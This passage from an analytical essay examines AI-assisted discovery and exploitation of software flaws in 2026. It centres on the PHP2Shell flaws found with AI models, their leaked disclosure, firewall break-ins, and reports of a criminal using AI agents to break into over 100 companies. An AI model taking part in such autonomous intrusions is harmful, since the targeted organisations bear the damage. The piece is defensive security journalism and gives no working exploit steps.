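The 1.1% is Flashpoint's 239 exploited flaws divided by the 21,667 disclosures it collected. VulnCheck's percentage implies about 35,000 disclosures in the same six months, so the firms also disagree on the number of disclosures.

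Much of the gap between VulnCheck's and Google's percentages comes from old flaws. VulnCheck counts a flaw from 2023 if the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2026, while Google counts only flaws disclosed in 2026. If we count only the 200 or so flaws that attackers used within a month of publication, VulnCheck's 1.4% falls to about 0.6%.

The rest probably comes from where each organisation looks and how much proof it requires. The first reports of attacks on VulnCheck's 495 flaws came from 79 sources, including several that specialise in add-ons for the website software WordPress. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable computers as decoys, and saw attacks on 61 of the flaws that way. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

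All four counts give a flaw the same weight whether attackers used it against one company or a million. They don't measure the damage or show whether the attacker had help from AI. They also lag behind the attacks, because evidence often surfaces months later and spies try to keep it hidden permanently.

Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that models were not yet good enough to find important unknown flaws, or that governments and brokers were finding them and keeping them secret. He thought the second explanation was less likely. Three weeks later, news broke that researchers using AI had found critical flaws in one of the most widely used programming languages, which makes the first explanation look doubtful too.

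### Targets, attempts and break-ins

In June, researchers found a server that a criminal crew had left open to the internet for 22 days. The crew broke into websites through publicly known flaws and packaged the access for sale. The Hacker News' *Exposed Hacker Server Reveals WP-SHELLSTORM Backdooring Thousands of WordPress Sites* (2026) reports that the server held target lists naming more than 1.4 million websites, far more than the thousands the crew backdoored.

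One research team found evidence of a break-in at 25,195 sites. Another, which counted only hidden back doors that still worked, found about 5,700. The crew's success rate varied widely between flaws. It tried one flaw on more than 560,000 sites and got into 77, about one in 7,300. It claimed to have got into 17,000 of 45,000 sites with another.

We can therefore learn very little about the number of break-ins from a count of attempts unless we also know how well the exploit works. This matters in the PHP case, where the most quoted number was millions of attempts.

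### The PHP flaws that seemed too hard to exploit

In October, developers of the web programming language PHP fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without logging in. About 70% of the websites whose server language is known use PHP, including those built with WordPress.

The underlying weakness was not new. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, wrote that people had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004 but could not produce one that worked. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) summarises a history of the flaws published by the PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development. In 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in years, a developer noticed signs of a problem in how PHP handles running out of memory.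 The security team tried several repairs, but the work stopped and restarted for months because the team had many other duties and feared releasing a bad fix.

AI then made the problem urgent. The security company Calif began auditing PHP in July 2026, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server using the same weakness. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, began its own investigation on 19 August and reported its findings five days later, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*.

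These teams used several models. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reported that, according to OpenAI, a researcher had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical PHP flaw. Sundararajan wrote that Calif combined OpenAI's models with human expertise and that Wiz used its own models. The PHP Foundation used Mythos and a restricted OpenAI model called Daybreak Red to analyse PHP and check other people's reports and exploits. None of these accounts credits Mythos with finding either flaw.

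The case bears directly on David Lindner's argument that finding more flaws changes little when so many known ones go unfixed. PHP's developers had known about this flaw for two years. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED, in a remark carried by The Vanguard USA, that it had gone unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Fixing it became urgent once a model could help build the exploit.

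Accounts differed on how much skill it took to find bugs with a model. Ryan Austin of Calif warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". But in a statement that the newsletter thezvi (2026) reprinted, Dan Lorenc of the software company Chainguard said one of the original researchers had told his company on a Friday that something was coming in PHP. He said Chainguard found the same issue that night with its own harness, a leading model and a prompt that basically asked for bad vulnerabilities in PHP.

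Lorenc's team had a big advantage in knowing there was something to find, as did the models in AISLE's test that received only the flawed function. The team also had a harness ready. Even so, a tip that named only the language was apparently enough for a capable team to find the flaw in one night. This makes it much harder to keep a flaw secret while developers prepare a patch, which took ten weeks in this case.

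At least four teams found this flaw, which also helps to answer Isaac Evans's question about whether different searchers find the same ones. That overlap favours defenders who search first, but it means they may not have long to finish the repair.

### How the secret got out

The PHP Foundation had spent weeks coordinating a release for 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives its account of what went wrong. The table combines that account with Amazon's observations from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Times are in UTC.

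| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to use PHP2Shell against one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start to spread online, with wrong details about timing and severity |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the patch and moves it forward a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies spread |
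| 21 October, about 02:00 | More attempts reach Amazon's decoys, apparently from several attackers |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard releases software containing the fix, more than six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch |

Chainguard's early release protected its own customers, but it also let anyone compare the old and new software to work out what had changed. The PHP Foundation accused the company of disregarding weeks of joint work. Lorenc apologised for adding to the maintainers' stress.

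Nobody has explained the attempt on 17 October. Amazon thought a real attacker was probably behind it, because the connection came through a commercial anonymity service, but could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. The attacker may have learned of them through a leak or found them independently. Xataka pointed out that there is no evidence that AI explains the attempt.

Many organisations took systems offline rather than wait for the patch. The US National Security Agency advised anyone who could not update at once to do so. French public bodies, the University of Vienna and the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre took websites down. The British government took down 32 of its services, largely as a precaution. The Internet Archive was also offline for a time. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for older versions of PHP and used other models to simulate attacks before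 they reopened the site.

One analysis that thezvi quoted looked at 7.2 million popular PHP websites and found that 46% of those that reveal their version ran one that no longer gets routine fixes. PHP's developers made limited repairs for some of these older versions, but not all.

### From millions of attempts to 25 servers

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had seen thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions.

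Cloudflare is well placed to count attempts because so much web traffic passes through its network. But it had also received technical details in advance and, by its own account, had protections running about nine hours before the disclosure, including for non-paying customers. Most of the attempts Prince counted after the announcement were therefore aimed at sites that already had some protection. His counts show how quickly attackers moved, but they are almost no use for estimating how many got in.

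At first, it seemed that nobody had. WIRED reported on 24 October that the PHP Foundation had seen no successful exploitation. The security firm Sophos had announced a breach at one customer, but withdrew that on 22 October after looking more closely, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. It had seen only scanning and a few failed attacks. (The correction did not reach everybody, and Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* repeated the original claim later.)

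These attempts failed because modern computers shuffle where a program's code sits in memory, and an attacker has to get past this defence. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar (*AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, 2026) that most of the publicly circulating exploits did not work reliably on real systems, and that many were "vibe coded", meaning people had an AI write them without understanding them well. He expected better ones to follow, and VulnCheck had already built one that worked against several versions of PHP with the memory defence switched on.

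The first proof that attackers had succeeded came on the same day as the WIRED article. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reports that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity saw attackers run commands on three of his decoy servers. He had set up the servers in a way that made attacks easier, so this showed that an exploit could work but not how often. On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its KEV catalogue.

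That day the security firm Dream also reported that attackers had broken into 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Twenty-four were Palo Alto Networks firewalls, and the other was a server that manages them. Three of the 25 belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers stole a password and a list of users from that organisation, then tried to get further. Dream could not establish whether they had succeeded. Palo Alto's researchers confirmed the findings on 29 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*.

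The break-ins had taken place on 23 and 24 October, so the PHP Foundation's statement was probably out of date by the time people read it. The foundation was being honest, but "We have seen no successful attacks" describes only what somebody has noticed. In the first days after a disclosure, that is weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded.

The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 that looked vulnerable, and broke into 24. Dream's Kfir Fleischer told Cybernews (*China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*) that only about 10% of attempts succeeded, even though the attackers had prepared for these particular machines. The rate would presumably be lower on an ordinary website, where they would know less about the server.

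PHP2Shell alone did not give attackers full control, so they combined it with Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Palo Alto released fixes for Fragnesia on its firewalls only in late November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks*. Firewalls that already had the PHP fix were safe from this route. Still, the banks that tested Mythos in May had worried about this kind of combination.

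Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attackers' systems, along with a hacking tool set up to work with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It also found about 40 scripts whose neat formatting suggested that AI had written some of them. But it had no direct evidence that AI had built the exploits or run the attack, and none of the tools it listed was Mythos. Dream suspected a Chinese group, mainly because of the targets, the language of the prompts and the time zone, but did not name one. Some headlines presented the Chinese link as more certain than Dream did.

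### AI agents that break in by themselves

PHP2Shell was a case of AI finding flaws, but two other reports that week described AI carrying out attacks. On 19 October, Reuters reported that a cybercriminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies autonomously. Two days later, Microsoft said that a hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to "automate attacks targeting hundreds of organizations globally". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, summarised both reports without naming the model behind either.

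The Reuters figure is more worrying because it counts companies that the agents got into, while Microsoft's counts companies that somebody targeted. Being targeted can mean little more than being on a list, as with the crew that listed 1.4 million websites. Neither description covers how the agents got in, which could have been through new flaws, old ones or stolen passwords.

An agent that can try known methods on hundreds of companies at once makes attacks cheaper, even if it discovers nothing new. Nobuo Miwa, who runs the Japanese security company S&J, compared a recent wave of attacks on Japanese companies to carpet bombing and said that "AI doesn't get tired". These agents fit Anthropic's warning about cheap attacks better than its warning about unknown flaws in every operating system. They are also hard to reconcile with Hutchins's view that AI would change little until criminals had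 an economic reason to switch, because automation can give them that reason while they keep using the same methods.

The evidence for other claims about October is much weaker. Many people speculated that AI had played a part in an attack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security firm Claroty showed that, with AI's help, they could build working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. That makes the theory plausible, but it doesn't show that this attacker used AI.

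### How much of this involved Mythos

There is no public evidence that an attacker used Mythos in any of these cases. Its only confirmed use was to help the PHP Foundation check reports and exploits. This gives some support to the view that restricting access would work, at least for this model.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because investigators rarely see which model an attacker used. Google could only infer from the style of a script that some model was involved, and Dream found tools but could not tell what the attackers had done with them. The company that runs a model has much better records, but it learns of an attack only if it recognises the user's requests as part of one.

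Anthropic's warning covered other models as well as Mythos, and GPT-5.6 Sol found a PHP flaw without any help from Mythos. The fear in May that Mythos itself would cause a wave of break-ins has not come true so far, but the PHP case bore out the broader concern that models of its kind would expose dangerous flaws faster than the world could comfortably repair them.

### A $6.3 billion theft without a new flaw

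The largest loss was at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, where thieves stole $6.3 billion. Unlike the cases above, that attack began when the thieves deceived employees. Nobody has put a comparable figure on the damage from PHP2Shell.

Hutchins and Lindner had this sort of attack in mind when they said criminals would carry on with what already worked. Even if an exchange patches every server, a thief can still get in when an employee gives them access.

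The sceptics' claim was about the share of break-ins that start with an exploit. One theft or one breached firewall barely changes that share, so the Binance theft can't show that exploits are unimportant. But the theft began with deception, which would not add an entry to a catalogue of exploited flaws, so a year with few exploited flaws could still bring heavy losses from theft.

### Two readings of "Black October"

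Security professionals started calling the month "Black October". On 17 October, a researcher reported weak keys behind certificates from eMudhra, which could let criminals impersonate legitimate websites. On the day of the PHP patch, the code-hosting company GitLab fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating, and someone tampered with a version of LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. Microsoft also issued its largest update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Claude's help.

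Jason Clinton, who works at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things were "going to get a lot worse before they get better", and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months, until the spring of 2028. OpenAI said it had found several significant flaws, including the PHP ones, and was working to fix them. It expected such findings to increase sharply in the coming months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thought that people could "just patch all the bugs", and wanted a different approach to defence.

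AI companies stand to gain from this message. Sundararajan compared them to war profiteers who can sell both attack and defence, and suggested that Clinton's post hinted at such a future. That seems unfair to Clinton, who told security chiefs to ask their boards for help with "the basics" and specifically not with AI. But it's a reasonable worry about the industry. When OpenAI announced its part in fixing PHP, it also announced $1 billion of subsidised access to its security products.

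Others were less alarmed by the same month's events. Austin, whose company had found the PHP flaws, told the Guardian that exploitation did not yet look widespread. Jake Williams of Hunter Strategy, a security consultancy, expected more old flaws to surface, but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Bloomberg's editors called fears of an AI cyber apocalypse "a bit premature". John David Pressman, a commenter whom thezvi quoted, said that a pile of urgent patches is better than the worst case, which is to receive no patches and wake up to find that somebody has stolen everything.

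Pressman's point fits most of the month's list. The eMudhra, GitLab and Microsoft stories were about people finding or fixing flaws, and the PHP2Shell story began that way too. Attackers are known to have got in only in the LiteLLM tampering, the firewall break-ins and the AI agents' intrusions. A record number of fixes in one month can look like a disaster from outside and still leave software safer than before.

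The two readings are also more alike than they seem. Clinton expected things to improve after about 18 months, and Williams expected more flaws before the supply ran low. They differ over how much damage attackers will do in the meantime. The events of October didn't settle that, because the flaw was difficult to exploit and Cloudflare and others had time to prepare defences. A flaw that was easier to exploit, or that an attacker found first, could have led to much more damage.

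### A month later

On 19 November, more than half of the roughly 50 million servers exposed to PHP2Shell were still unpatched, according to Censys figures in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). Censys is an internet-scanning company. Unlike an ordinary patch, this one had come with an advance warning, round-the-clock news coverage and NSA advice to disconnect anything that people could not update.

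If over 25 million servers were still unpatched, fast patching can't be the main reason so few break-ins have come to light. Bigger reasons were probably the difficulty of the exploit and protective services such as Cloudflare's, which can block known attacks on a server that its owner hasn't updated. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed. The patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed, which is why Amazon advised organisations to search their records back to 17 October.

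PHP's developers released fixes for another set of critical flaws on the same day. These flaws affected only unusual set-ups, so the developers fixed them in a regular update instead of an emergency one. The *News Archive* (2026) on PHP's website also lists a warning about a flaw related to one of those from October and a fix for third-party compression software. All of these notices came within weeks of the emergency patch.

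This is the more realistic danger for the clinics with the booking program. If the program runs on PHP, each clinic has to install these updates on its own server or wait for a supplier to do it, and many small organisations have nobody responsible for watching for them. In December, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to install patches within hours. By then, most of the servers exposed in October had gone at least four weeks without one.
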